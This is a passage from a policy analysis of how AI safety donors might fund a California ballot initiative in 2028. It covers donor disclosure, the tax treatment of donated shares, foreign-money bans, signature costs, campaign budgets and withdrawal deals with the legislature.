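| Its ten largest donors of $10,000 or more | After it has raised $1 million | 3 business days, or 2 in the last 16 days |
| Each gift of $1,000 or more | Last 90 days | 24 hours |

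A person or company that gives $10,000 or more in a year also becomes a "major donor committee" and must file its own reports. The fines are small, at $10 a day for a late report and up to $5,000 for each report a committee never files. A company with $100 million to spend would hardly notice them, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

### What voters see

People see the names of large donors before they sign a petition. When a committee pays to circulate one, the California Secretary of State requires an "Official Top Funders" list, either on the petition or on a separate sheet. The list names the three largest donors of $50,000 or more, and the committee generally has to check it every month, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. If OpenAI had given the merged chatbot measure the $10 million it reportedly promised, circulators would have had to show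 OpenAI's name to everyone they approached.

Advertisements must also name the top three donors. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Advertisement Disclosures* (2024) requires a 30-second television advertisement to show the names for at least five seconds. If the ranking changes, the committee has five business days to correct its broadcast and online advertisements. A committee can't hide a donor by passing earmarked money through a second committee for the same measure, because the second committee must name the original source. A committee that breaks these rules may owe up to three times the cost of the advertisement, so hiding a donor in a $2 million television campaign could lead to a $6 million penalty.

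Two advertising rules could be awkward for an AI safety campaign. If the campaign pays a researcher $5,000 or more to appear in an ad, the ad must disclose the payment. If it uses AI to make a realistic scene, such as a hospital losing power in a cyberattack, the ad must include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Political Advertising Disclosure* (2025), and opponents would draw attention to that label.

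A committee's name must also include its sponsor, meaning an organisation that supplies at least 80 percent of its money, does nearly all its administration or sets its policies on raising and spending money. Individuals never count as sponsors, so a billionaire who paid for nearly everything would appear only in the list of top funders, while a nonprofit that did the same would appear in the committee's name.

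### When a nonprofit must name its donors

Most nonprofits don't publish their donors' names, but California makes them do so if they spend enough on a measure. The threshold is $50,000 in 12 months or $100,000 in four years, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Multipurpose Organization Reporting Political Spending Fact Sheet* (2020). Paid staff time counts as spending, according to a flowchart in the Alliance for Justice's *Nonprofit Requirements for California Ballot Measures* (2023). If a nonprofit raises money specifically for a measure, the threshold is $2,000.

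The nonprofit first names everyone who gave $100 or more for political use in California. If those gifts don't cover what it spent, it also names other donors who gave $1,000 or more, starting with the most recent.

Suppose an AI safety nonprofit spends $300,000 of its general funds on an initiative on September 1. Its latest gifts were $120,000 on August 25, $100,000 on August 10 and $200,000 on July 15. The two August gifts cover only $220,000 of that spending, so the nonprofit must also name the July donor. That donor may have meant to fund technical research and may never have heard of the initiative.

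Donors can avoid this by stating in writing that the nonprofit may not use their gift for politics. The rule also exempts grants from private foundations that comply with the federal limits on lobbying. A nonprofit planning to support an initiative would be wise to warn its donors, particularly those who work at AI companies, before it spends anything.

### What $10 million of AI shares can do

Federal tax law treats voters deciding on an initiative as legislators, so a charity that asks them to vote yes is lobbying. A public charity, or 501(c)(3), may do a limited amount of lobbying. Under the test that many charities choose, the limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 of annual charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest. A charity that spends $5 million a year on its charitable work can spend $400,000 of it on lobbying.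 The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year.

A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group can spend all its money on ballot measures, but its donors get no tax deduction. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family, face a 20 percent tax on anything they spend on lobbying. They face a much larger tax if they don't correct the mistake. They may not earmark a grant for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that lobbies.

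A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity could let some of that money fund lobbying, which would count towards the charity's own lobbying limit, but most such charities refuse.

An employee in California who sold $10 million of AI company shares, after paying almost nothing for them and holding them for more than a year, would owe 23.8 percent in federal tax and 13.3 percent in state tax at the top rates.

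| What the employee does | Tax on the gain | Federal deduction | What the campaign could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the shares and gives the cash to the committee | About $3.7 million | None | About $6.3 million |
| Gives the shares to a 501(c)(4) group | None | None | $10 million |
| Gives the shares to a public charity | None | Up to $10 million | At most $1 million a year, from the charity's lobbying allowance |
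| Gives the shares to a donor-advised fund | None | Up to $10 million | Usually nothing directly |
| Gives the shares to a private foundation | None | Up to $10 million if the shares are publicly traded; otherwise only what the employee paid for them | Nothing directly without a penalty tax |

The 501(c)(4) group is the best choice to fund a campaign. The employee owes no gift tax, and the group pays no tax on the gain when it sells the shares, as long as it stays out of candidate elections. This gives the campaign $3.7 million more than if the employee had sold the shares first. The employee gives up a deduction that could have saved up to $3.5 million in federal tax, although few people have enough income to use all of it in one year.

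The $10 million can be split. A charity can pay for public education and research on AI risks, and usually for early work on an initiative, because federal rules don't treat an initiative as legislation until petitions circulate. The employee could give some of the shares to a charity for this work, deduct that gift, and give the rest to a 501(c)(4) group for the campaign.

Giving shares raises two practical problems. If the employee has already agreed to sell them, the tax authorities will probably tax the gain anyway. Shares in a private company also often can't be transferred without the company's consent, so an AI company might be able to stop its employees from using their shares to fund a measure it opposed. Employees who expect to give would want to read their share agreements well before the petition drive.

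AI companies that oppose an initiative have no tax advantage, because federal law does not let businesses deduct money they spend trying to influence voters.

### Foreign money

Federal law bans foreign nationals from giving money in connection with any federal, state or local election. In 2021, however, the Federal Election Commission dismissed a complaint about a foreign-owned mining company's spending against a Montana initiative, reasoning that a vote on a ballot measure is not an "election" under the ban. That left states to decide whether to prohibit foreign spending on ballot measures.

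Ohio passed one of the strictest bans on foreign money in ballot campaigns in June 2024. Its supporters objected to money that the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss had given to American groups active in the state's ballot campaigns. The law covers even permanent residents, who can legally give to candidates for Congress. A federal judge blocked it that August, mainly to protect permanent residents' freedom of speech, but an appeals court let it take effect in October while the case continued.

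Kansas, Kentucky and Missouri passed their own bans in 2025. The Kansas law also restricts American groups that have recently taken large sums from foreigners, which could affect AI safety nonprofits with European donors.

Maine's voters passed one such ban in 2023, covering any company in which a foreign government owned 5 percent or more, but in July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking it. A similar law that survived a court challenge could matter a good deal to AI companies, because several have taken investment from Gulf states' funds.

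California used to bar only foreign governments and "foreign principals", such as foreign companies, from funding ballot measures. Since January 1, 2026, it has barred all foreign nationals except permanent residents and people with current protection under the federal programme for immigrants who arrived as children, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Recent Changes to the Political Reform Act* (2026). The ban covers people on temporary work visas.

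The ban on contributions from people without US citizenship or a green card rules out many AI researchers in San Francisco, including some who might be eager to pay for safety rules. It also affects wealthy donors abroad. Ballotpedia reported that Poornima Ramarao's coalition had asked Vitalik Buterin, the Canadian co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, for money. Without US citizenship or a green card, Buterin could not legally have paid for the coalition's 2026 petition drive. A campaign that takes gifts online has to use a payment processor that flags foreign internet addresses, but a researcher on a visa in California would pass that check. The campaign should therefore ask large donors about their immigration status before accepting their money.

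### Hidden donors and the complaints about AI measures

In California's best-known case of hidden money, an Arizona nonprofit called Americans for Responsible Leadership gave $11 million in 2012 to a committee opposing a tax increase and supporting limits on unions' political spending. The Fair Political Practices Commission sued to find out where the money came from, and the California Supreme Court ordered the group to hand over its records. The group admitted the day before the election that the money had passed through two other nonprofits. The committee lost both votes, and in 2013 the groups involved agreed to pay a $1 million fine. The legislature then passed the rules that now require nonprofits to name their donors.

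A case in Washington State is closer to what an AI initiative might face. In 2013 the Grocery Manufacturers Association spent $11 million against an initiative to label genetically modified food. It had collected the money from food companies without naming them, to protect their brands. Voters narrowly rejected the initiative. The state's supreme court upheld an $18 million penalty in 2022, more than eight years after the vote and too late to help the side that lost. AI companies that sell to the public would have the same reason to give through a trade association.

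In July 2025, OpenAI complained to the commission about the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which later filed the Ramarao measure, one of the 2026 AI filings. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reports that OpenAI accused the coalition of breaking lobbying rules and of having hidden ties to Elon Musk. The coalition had supported a bill that could have obstructed OpenAI's restructuring.

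In early 2026 OpenAI asked the commission to investigate Alexander Oldham's connections in the technology industry, and questioned whether he was linked to the coalition. Oldham said he had never heard of the coalition. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), he described himself as a "nobody" who had worked for his family's boat charter business, and said he had written both measures himself with help from chatbots. He then dropped the measures.

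Even if secret backers had funded Oldham's proposals, they might not have broken the rules on ballot measure committees. If he never circulated a petition, the proposals never became measures, and nobody had to report paying for them. The complaint still put pressure on Oldham, who had no campaign behind him. Donors can legally stay anonymous while paying for early drafting and polling, but an AI company is likely to start looking for them as soon as someone files a proposal.

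## Collecting signatures and budgeting the campaign

An AI initiative statute would need about 666,000 valid signatures to reach the November 2028 ballot, about 120,000 more than the AI measures filed for 2026 needed. Collecting them would probably cost about $15 million. In 2019, Hurford estimated that an entire campaign usually cost $12 million at most.

### The calendar for November 2028

Since July 2011, California has put initiatives only on statewide general election ballots, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*. The California Association of Realtors' *Ballot Basics* notes that the legislature made this rule in a 2011 law, SB 202. A proposed 2026 initiative would have allowed votes at primaries again, according to Ballotpedia's *California Allow Voting on Citizen Initiatives at Primary Elections Measure (2026)*, but it was not among the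 nine that qualified. The June 2028 primary is therefore not an option. A special statewide election could bring the vote forward, but a campaign can't count on one.

The election is on November 7, 2028, and the secretary of state must certify measures 131 days earlier, on June 29. The dates in the table are counted back from June 29, assuming that sponsors use all 180 days to collect signatures and that the state recommends allowing as much time to check them as it did in 2026.

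| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| File the text | – | About August 20, 2027 |
| Public comment and changes to the text | 35 days from filing | About September 24, 2027 |
| Cost estimate, then title and summary | 65 days from filing | About October 24, 2027 |
| Collect signatures | 180 days | About April 21, 2028 |
| Counties check the signatures | About 10 weeks | June 29, 2028 |

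Of the 65 days, state finance officials get 50 to estimate the measure's cost and the attorney general gets 15 to finish the title and summary, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017). Officials used all 65 days on Oldham's measures. Nobody may collect signatures until the title and summary are ready.

Sponsors must notify the secretary of state as soon as they have a quarter of the required signatures, which would be about 167,000 for 2028. Both houses of the legislature then hold joint public hearings on the measure. Legislators can't amend it or keep it off the ballot, but AI companies could use the hearings to attack the text months before the vote.

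Filing in August 2027 would let donors see what the legislature had enacted before they paid for signatures, because Governor-elect Becerra will have signed or vetoed most of that year's bills by mid-October. If the campaign filed in early 2027, circulators could work in the summer, when fewer campaigns are hiring. But donors might pay for a measure that the legislature later makes unnecessary, and AI companies would have longer to prepare a countermeasure.

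### How counties check signatures

Sponsors deliver their petitions to the counties, which count the signatures. If there are enough in total, county officials check a random sample to estimate how many are valid. A petition passes if the estimate is above 110 percent of the requirement, as it was for a measure on health clinics (California Secretary of State, 2026). If the estimate is between 95 and 110 percent, officials check every signature, and below 95 percent the petition fails, according to the California Secretary of State.

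A full check of signatures can delay a measure by two years. For 2026, the state recommended submitting signatures by April 17 for a random sample but by January 12 for a full check, according to Ballotpedia's *California Changes to Initiative Process and Requirements Initiative (2026)*. The sponsor of a measure on home loans for University of California staff had a quarter of the signatures by January 2026, but the full check did not end until October 2. The measure is now on the California Secretary of State's list for November 2028. An AI measure delayed the same way in 2028 would wait until 2030. To leave time for a full check and still have 180 days for signatures, sponsors would need to file by about mid-May 2027.

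Duplicates do far more damage than other invalid signatures. If a voter signs twice and officials check 3 percent of the petition, the chance that both signatures fall in the sample is 0.03 × 0.03, or about 1 in 1,100. Each pair that officials find therefore implies about 1,100 such pairs in the whole petition, so finding a few dozen could pull an otherwise good petition below 110 percent.

### How many signatures a campaign must collect

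The number of signatures required depends on how many votes were cast in the last election for governor. Becerra and Hilton together received 13,321,284 votes in a nearly complete count. A statute would need signatures equal to 5 percent of that total, or 666,065, which is 22 percent more than the 546,651 needed in 2026. A constitutional amendment would need 8 percent, or about 1,066,000.

The final signature requirement may be slightly higher. Geraghty (2026) reported in *Heck of a Job, California!* that California had counted 13,386,237 ballots by November 17 and estimated that about 128,000 remained. Even if all of these ballots, counted or not, included a vote for governor, the requirement would be only about 676,000 signatures. The state will post certified results by December 11, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results*.

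Campaigns normally collect about 20 percent more signatures than they need, according to Rethink Priorities, but that margin could easily be too small in California. Roughly three quarters of the signatures for the California pandemic initiative were valid, and the share was similar for Oregon's animal abuse measure. At 75 percent validity, a campaign with 20 percent extra would have only 90 percent of the valid signatures it needed, so it would fall short even if officials checked every signature.

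For the 2026 requirement, the sum was:

- 546,651 × 1.10 = 601,317 valid signatures to pass on a random sample;
- 601,317 ÷ 0.75 = about 802,000 signatures to collect;
- 802,000 × $15 = about $12 million.

By the same calculation, a 2028 campaign would need 732,672 valid signatures, so it would have to collect about 977,000, at a cost of $14.7 million. If only 65 percent of the signatures were valid, the cost would rise to $16.9 million. A constitutional amendment would cost about $23 million at 75 percent validity.

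### The paid petition industry

Volunteers almost never collect enough signatures in 180 days, according to the Hoover Institution. It treats the mostly volunteer drive for Proposition 39, the 2026 voter identification measure, as a rare exception. Most sponsors hire a petition firm, which pays circulators for each signature they collect. Two firms, the Monaco Group and PCI Consultants, handled four of the five California petitions in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California ballot initiative petition signature costs*.

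States can't ban paying people to collect signatures. Colorado once made it a felony to pay circulators, and sponsors of an initiative to deregulate trucking sued because they doubted that volunteers could collect enough signatures in six months. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban. The justices reasoned that a circulator has to persuade people to sign, which is political speech, and that the ban left sponsors with fewer people to speak for them. Colorado argued that the ban prevented fraud, but the court thought laws against forgery already did that.

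States may still regulate how sponsors pay signature gatherers. In 2006 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld Oregon's ban on paying them per signature. California's legislature has passed similar bans, but Governors Jerry Brown and Gavin Newsom vetoed them. If Becerra signed one in 2027, firms would have to pay gatherers by the hour, and petitions for 2028 would probably cost more.

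Circulators usually carry several petitions at once, and they offer voters the one that pays them the most first. Nine initiatives qualified for California's 2026 ballot, according to the California Secretary of State (2026), and campaigns that later withdrew or fell short had also hired circulators. Rates rise as the deadline approaches. An AI company that launched a countermeasure would also hire circulators, which would raise the safety campaign's costs even if the countermeasure never reached the ballot.

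A circulator paid $15 per signature can earn $150 by inventing ten names. Circulators must declare under penalty of perjury that they saw each person sign, and officials compare signatures with voter registration records. These checks protect the state better than they protect the sponsor, who may already have paid for the forgeries and be left with too few valid signatures. In 2022, forged signatures from paid circulators kept five Republican candidates for governor of Michigan off the primary ballot.

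Many invalid signatures are honest mistakes. Some signers aren't registered to vote or have moved. California also requires a separate petition sheet for each county, so a circulator in San Francisco who meets a voter from Oakland needs a sheet for Alameda County. Officials can reject a whole sheet if the circulator fills in the declaration incorrectly. A campaign would benefit from checking a sample every week and refusing to pay for bad sheets, because it can still replace the lost signatures in March but not in May.

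### Why petitions have become so expensive

The price of a petition in California more than doubled between 2020 and 2022. The national averages in the table come from Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure cost-per-required-signature (CPRS) analyses*, and most of the other figures come from its California page. The California figures for 2016 come from Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure signature costs, 2026*.

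| Year | National average per required signature | California average per required signature | Average cost of a California petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.63 | $6.20 | $2.9 million |
| 2018 | $6.52 | $6.07 | $2.6 million |
| 2020 | $8.09 | $7.22 | $4.4 million |
| 2022 | $12.70 | $16.18 | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $14.87 | $15.08 | $8.5 million |

Ballotpedia calculates these averages by dividing the total cost by the number of signatures the law requires. Campaigns collect many more than that, so a circulator earns less per signature than the average. If the 2024 campaigns collected about 47 percent extra, as in the calculation above, they paid about $10 for each signature they collected.

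The $15 in the calculation is the rate for a single signature that the *New York Times* found in California earlier in 2026, according to *New York Times Story on Paid Petitioners* (Winger, 2026). It works out to $22 per required signature, well above the 2024 average but about what the two most expensive California petitions cost in 2022. At the 2024 average, a 2028 petition would cost $10 million, but it would be safer for donors to budget $15 million.

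Starting late can make a petition drive more expensive because it leaves less time to collect signatures. Every petition must contain the full text of the measure, so a 40-page AI statute also costs more to print and is more awkward to carry than a short one. State petition rules, such as Missouri's and Florida's, can raise the price further.

Collecting signatures in Michigan and Arizona, the more promising states for a trial, is not much cheaper than in California. A 2022 abortion rights petition in Michigan cost $9.6 million and a 2024 one in Arizona cost $9.3 million, both more than the average California petition in 2024. Those petitions were for constitutional amendments, which need more signatures than an ordinary AI statute would. But most of the savings from starting in either state would still have to come from lower advertising costs.

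### A full budget

Collecting signatures usually accounts for less than half of a campaign's cost. In 2024, initiative campaigns across the country spent 21 percent of their contributions on petitions, according to Ballotpedia's *2024 ballot initiatives reach record-high cost per signature* (2024). The table gives rough budgets for two possible measures in 2028. The signature figures come from the calculation above, except that the budget for the training cap allows $20 a signature in case opponents are also hiring circulators. The other figures are guesses guided by what recent California campaigns spent.

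| Item | Independent audits, moderate opposition | Training cap, heavy opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Lawyers before the vote | $1 million | $2 million |
| Signatures | $14.7 million | $19.5 million |
| Staff and financial reports | $2 million | $4 million |
| Advertising | $15 million | $70 million |
| Reserve for a countermeasure or late attack | $4 million | $15 million |
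| Defence in court after a win | $3 million | $6 million |
| **Total** | **$40.2 million** | **$117.5 million** |

The audit budget is close to the $41 million that supporters of Proposition 45 spent on their losing 2026 campaign. The cap budget is about three and a half times what supporters of the billionaire tax raised.

Past budgets may overstate what a campaign needs. Hurford and Schukraft point out that campaigns tend to spend whatever they raise, so a campaign that won with $12 million might also have won with $10 million.

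The legal budget has to cover lawsuits as well as drafting. Opponents can challenge the signatures, and either side can sue over the official title and summary. Rethink Priorities counted 97 lawsuits over ballot wording between 2008 and 2018, a period in which 403 statewide initiatives reached the ballot. Sponsors ended up with wording they didn't want in 27 of those cases and lost their place on the ballot in five more. Legal costs can continue for years after a win. Lawsuits over the 2008 farm animal measure, Proposition 2, and over a related law on egg sales did not end until January 2019.

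Donors would risk their money in stages. They could poll and draft an audit measure for perhaps $1 million and stop if the poll results were poor. By the time the state certified the measure, they would have spent about $17 million. They would still need to have the rest of the money before the petition drive, to avoid the fate of the California pandemic measure.

### How much AI companies might spend

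KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that candidates backed by tech-funded political committees mostly won in California's 2026 elections, usually as Democrats in safe districts. One committee, funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires, spent nearly $4 million on an Assembly race north of San Francisco. Its candidate lost to Jackie Elward, a city council member with union support, who made the spending a campaign issue.

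California has 80 Assembly districts, so spending at that rate across the state would come to about $320 million. This estimate is crude because statewide television reaches voters more cheaply than a local campaign does, and because two billionaires don't represent the whole AI industry. But opponents of the billionaire tax contributed a similar amount, $378 million, so a total of that size is possible.

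A company's financial stake in a measure is probably a better guide to how much it will spend on opposing it than its spending on candidates. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year in California and expects a safety rule to delay its releases there by a month each year, at a cost of about $400 million. A $100 million campaign that cut the measure's chance of passing by 25 percentage points would save the developer $100 million a year on average, so it would pay for itself in the first year. A rule that required audits but didn't delay releases might cost the same company $20 million a year. Spending more than about $15 million on opposing that rule would make little sense, even if the company expected it to apply for three years and was sure that the campaign would cut its chance of passing by the same 25 points.

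On that reasoning, a measure on audits might face $20 million to $60 million in combined opposition spending from several companies, and a training cap might face $150 million to $400 million. These ranges are guesses. Companies might spend far more against audits if they thought other states would copy the rule, or less if they feared seeming to have something to hide.

### Is it worth the money?

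Hurford and Schukraft list what a cost-effectiveness estimate would have to include: the campaign's cost and odds, lawsuits, later repeal, the effect of a defeat, and what lobbying could achieve instead. They offer no formula, but most of these factors fit into a short one:

> Gain = Q × [W × S × (1 − A) − (1 − W) × D]

The gain is the increase in the chance that California ends up with the law. Q is the chance that the measure qualifies, W is the chance that it then wins, and S is the chance that it survives the courts, Congress and the legislature. A is the chance that legislators would enact an equally strong law anyway. D is how far that chance falls if voters reject the measure.

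The numbers below are judgments, though some start from past results. California voters approve about 35 percent of the initiatives that reach the ballot. An audit measure should do somewhat better if donors drop it when early polls are weak, and a training cap should do somewhat worse because of the opposition it would face. Petitions often fail (22 of the 49 animal measures that Rethink Priorities examined did not get enough signatures), but a campaign that can afford a petition firm should usually qualify for the ballot.

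| | Independent audits | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Q: qualifies | 90% | 85% |
| W: wins if it qualifies | 45% | 30% |
| S: survives after winning | 60% | 60% |
| A: legislature would enact it anyway | 40% | 10% |
| D: fall in that chance after a defeat | 10 points | 5 points |
| Gain in the chance of having the law | 9.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Expected spending | $36 million | $100 million |
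| Spending per point gained | $3.8 million | $9.3 million |

For audits, the sum is 0.9 × [0.45 × 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.55 × 0.1] = 0.096. Expected spending is below the full budget because the campaign won't have to pay for advertising if the measure fails to qualify, or for a court defence if voters reject it.

By this estimate, the audit campaign is worthwhile only for donors who would pay at least $380 million for a guaranteed audit law. For the training cap, the threshold is about $930 million. Donors who think a cap would noticeably lower the risk of a catastrophe could easily value it at more than that, but those who expect developers to move their training to Texas would not.

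The estimate for audits depends heavily on whether the legislature would act without an initiative. If the chance that Becerra and legislators would enact an equally strong law were 70 percent instead of 40, the gain would fall from 9.6 points to 2.3, and each point would cost about $16 million. The measure would also need at least a 36 percent chance of winning to avoid doing more harm than good, which is about the average for California initiatives.

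A defeat would do harm because legislators would take it as proof that Californians don't care about AI safety, even if voters only disliked the sponsors or found the text too complicated. The table assumes a 10-point fall, which may be too small if the measure loses badly.

People who once promoted initiatives have become more worried about this kind of damage. Jonas Vollmer, who led the Zurich aid campaign, first argued that its publicity would justify the effort whatever the result. He later told Hurford and Schukraft that he had underestimated the risk of the public debate going very badly. One of Rethink Priorities' chief executives wrote in a later comment on the essay that a poorly planned or legally weak initiative could do harm and crowd out a better one. Two groups of AI safety donors could crowd each other out in 2028 by filing separate measures and bidding for the same circulators.

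Donors can also use the estimate to compare an initiative with lobbying. If spending $36 million to support the bills now before legislators would raise the chance of a strong audit law by more than 10 percentage points, lobbying would be the better use of the money. That would be a very large lobbying budget in Sacramento, so lobbying may well be the better option for audits. It is much less likely to be the better option for a training cap, which few legislators are ready to support.

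## Using a qualified measure to bargain with the legislature

Donors can combine an initiative with lobbying. In California, sponsors can qualify a measure and then offer to withdraw it if legislators pass an acceptable bill. If the two sides reach a deal, the sponsors save most of what they would have spent on advertising and avoid the risk of a public defeat.

### The 2014 law

Until 2014, sponsors who had submitted enough signatures could not stop the vote, even if they found a mistake in their own text. KQED's *The New Normal in California's Direct Democracy Process* reports that Darrell Steinberg, then leader of the state Senate, wrote SB 1253 to encourage sponsors to negotiate. Common Cause's *Ballot Initiative Transparency Act* promoted the bill partly as a way for sponsors to withdraw measures with legal flaws.

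Sponsors can now withdraw a measure until the secretary of state certifies it. For the November 2028 election, that deadline is June 29. A UC Davis study found that the legislature's hearings on initiatives got little attention from the public or the press, so most of the pressure on legislators comes from the June deadline.

At first, a deal required a lot of trust. If sponsors withdrew before the governor signed the bill, the governor could still veto it. If the governor signed first, the sponsors could go ahead with their measure anyway. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 297* (2023) mostly solved this by letting sponsors file a withdrawal that takes effect only if a particular bill becomes law before the deadline. If legislators amend the bill after the sponsors file, the withdrawal fails. But the procedure doesn't stop legislators from weakening the new law a year later.

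Since 2024, a majority of a measure's official proponents has been able to withdraw it after filing the petition. Donors who pay for the signatures have no vote on withdrawal, so they would want to agree with the proponents in advance on which bills would be acceptable. According to Capitol Weekly's *California Legislature can negotiate measures off the ballot*, it is a crime for a proponent to seek or take money or anything else of value for withdrawing a petition after filing it. An AI company could offer to support a bill, but it could not safely offer a grant to a proponent's nonprofit.

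### The privacy measures of 2018 and 2020

The best precedent for AI safety donors is the privacy campaign of Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. In 2017 legislators let a privacy bill stall under pressure from technology companies, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?* That autumn, Mactaggart filed an initiative that would have let people find out what data a company held about them and stop the company from selling it.

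Mactaggart's campaign submitted 625,000 signatures in May 2018, 71 percent more than the law required. The measure qualified on June 25. Three days later, both houses unanimously passed a compromise bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative. According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, the campaign had spent $2.97 million, nearly all of it Mactaggart's money. Opponents, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, had raised $2.15 million.

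The act was weaker than the initiative in some ways. It limited people's right to sue, gave companies 30 days to fix a violation before they faced a fine, and let them charge more to customers who refused to have their data sold. But it gave people a right to have their data deleted, which the initiative lacked, and it lowered the annual revenue at which companies were covered from $50 million to $25 million.

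The initiative almost certainly caused this law. Legislators had dropped a similar bill the year before but passed this one unanimously just before the deadline. Mactaggart was also lucky with the timing. In early 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and Facebook stopped funding the opposition that April. The evidence that an initiative caused Adam's Law, the 2026 law on children and chatbots, is much weaker.

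The act would not take effect until 2020, and technology companies spent 2019 lobbying to weaken it. Accounts differ on how well they did. KQED reported that Mactaggart was unhappy with the amendments that followed. According to Packet Storm's *The Fight Over The Fight For Californias Privacy Future*, bills to cut the law back failed, as did bills to close the "enormous loopholes" left by the rushed drafting. Bob Hertzberg, a state senator who had helped negotiate the 2018 deal, advised Mactaggart to go straight to the voters this time.

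Mactaggart did so with Proposition 24, whose amendment clause allowed changes only if they furthered its purpose. "The only thing I want to make sure is they can't undo the act," he said, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. He spent more than $6.5 million, while opponents raised $52,000. Voters approved the measure by 56.2 to 43.8 percent.

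Some of Mactaggart's former allies opposed Proposition 24. Mary Stone Ross, who had worked with him on the 2018 measure, said Proposition 24 went too far. In the California Secretary of State's voter guide, opponents complained that Mactaggart had taken advice from technology companies and rejected nearly every suggestion from 11 privacy and consumer groups. Sponsors who bargain with an industry and then return to the ballot may lose other campaigners' trust.

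### What other sponsors have won

Companies have used the 2014 law at least as well as campaigners have. The table lists some of the companies' deals and one that trial lawyers made.

| Sponsors | What their measure would have done | What they got for withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Soda companies and other businesses (2018) | Required a two-thirds vote for local taxes | A ban on new local soda taxes through 2030 |
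| Paint makers (2018) | Moved the cost of cleaning up lead paint to the state | Legislators dropped several bills against the industry |
| Employers (2024) | Repealed a law that lets workers sue over workplace violations | Changes to the law |
| Uber (2026) | Capped lawyers' fees and limited medical payments after car crashes | Limits on some medical payments, for crashes in ride-hailing cars only |
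| Trial lawyers (2026) | Made Uber more liable for sexual misconduct | Stricter background checks on drivers, repeated every year |

The soda companies' measure threatened to make all local taxes harder to pass, which legislators feared far more than losing soda taxes. State senator Scott Wiener compared the measure to "a nuclear weapon" aimed at government. An AI company could copy this tactic by qualifying a measure that legislators dread on a subject unrelated to AI, then offering to withdraw it in return for weaker AI rules.

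After Uber had raised $78 million for its campaign, the trial lawyers' group Consumer Attorneys of California responded with a countermeasure and about $77 million, CalMatters reported. Both sides advertised heavily before they announced a deal on June 18, a week before the deadline. "They were waiting for us to blink and we didn't," the lawyers' leader said in a news report that the California State Senate posted. AI companies could easily afford to fund a countermeasure to an initiative backed by AI safety donors.

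Talks over the billionaire tax failed that same month. The union sponsoring it offered to lower the tax from 5 percent to 2 percent, and Governor Newsom immediately rejected the offer as "poorly designed." Newsom objected to the tax itself, so a smaller one did not appeal to him. Opponents were also well funded and had two countermeasures headed for the ballot, and voters later rejected the tax.

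Yet on June 24 the same union made a deal with the California Hospital Association, Ballotpedia reported. The union withdrew a measure capping hospital executives' pay at $450,000, and the hospitals withdrew one restricting unions' political spending. Each side badly wanted to stop the other's measure. An AI safety campaign could probably make a deal more easily on audits, which Anthropic has already supported in a milder form, than on a training cap that companies reject outright.

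### How common deals are

Ballotpedia counts 19 qualified measures that sponsors have withdrawn since the law changed. It gives separate figures for most elections, but not for 2020 and 2022, so the combined figure for those two years is 19 minus the others.

| Election | Qualified measures withdrawn |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 |
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2020 and 2022 together | 4 |
| 2024 | 6 |
| 2026 | 5 |

Sponsors withdrew six of the 12 measures that qualified in 2024 and five of the 14 that qualified in 2026. Two of the six withdrawn 2024 measures were veto referendums, which sponsors could not withdraw before 2023.

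These figures are a rough guide to the number of deals. The five withdrawals in 2026 came from only three deals, and Ballotpedia notes that some campaigns in 2024 withdrew because they changed strategy. But the count also leaves out measures that sponsors dropped before qualifying. In 2016, for example, unions abandoned minimum wage initiatives, only one of which had qualified, after Governor Brown and legislators agreed to raise the wage to $15 an hour.

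### Why both sides may prefer a bill

An initiative campaign is expensive for both sides, and neither can be sure of winning. Suppose an audit measure has qualified for 2028 and has a 45 percent chance of passing. AI companies would spend $40 million opposing it, and if it passed, it would cost them $300 million over several years. The donors still have to spend $23 million on the campaign, and a guaranteed law of this strength would be worth $400 million to them.

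- For the companies, a vote has an expected cost of 0.45 × $300 million + $40 million = $175 million. That is 58 percent of what the full measure would cost them.
- For the donors, a vote has an expected value of 0.45 × $400 million − $23 million = $157 million. That is 39 percent of what the full measure is worth to them.

Both sides would therefore gain from a bill between 39 and 58 percent as strong as the initiative. They would gain only because a deal would save them the money they would have spent on campaigning. If campaigns were free, both sides would value the vote the same as a bill 45 percent as strong, so no bill would leave both better off.

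If the donors spent all their money on signatures, the measure's chance of passing might fall to 15 percent, and the companies might need only $5 million to defeat it. The companies would then accept a bill at most 17 percent as strong as the initiative. The sponsors of California's pandemic measure were in this position when they settled in 2024.

The example leaves out the damage a defeat would do, which would make donors more willing to settle. It also treats the companies as able to pass a bill, which only legislators can do. Legislators have reason to prefer a bill to a ballot measure, because they can write it themselves and amend it later without asking voters. But if they already intend to pass a strong audit law, donors gain little from threatening them with one.

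A threat is more credible if the sponsors would be happy to go to a vote. Mactaggart said he hadn't originally planned to use his initiative as leverage, which probably helped. Independent polling, money already in the committee's account and a legal opinion on the text would also help. In 2024 the California Supreme Court removed a tax initiative from the ballot, so legislators didn't need to bargain over it.

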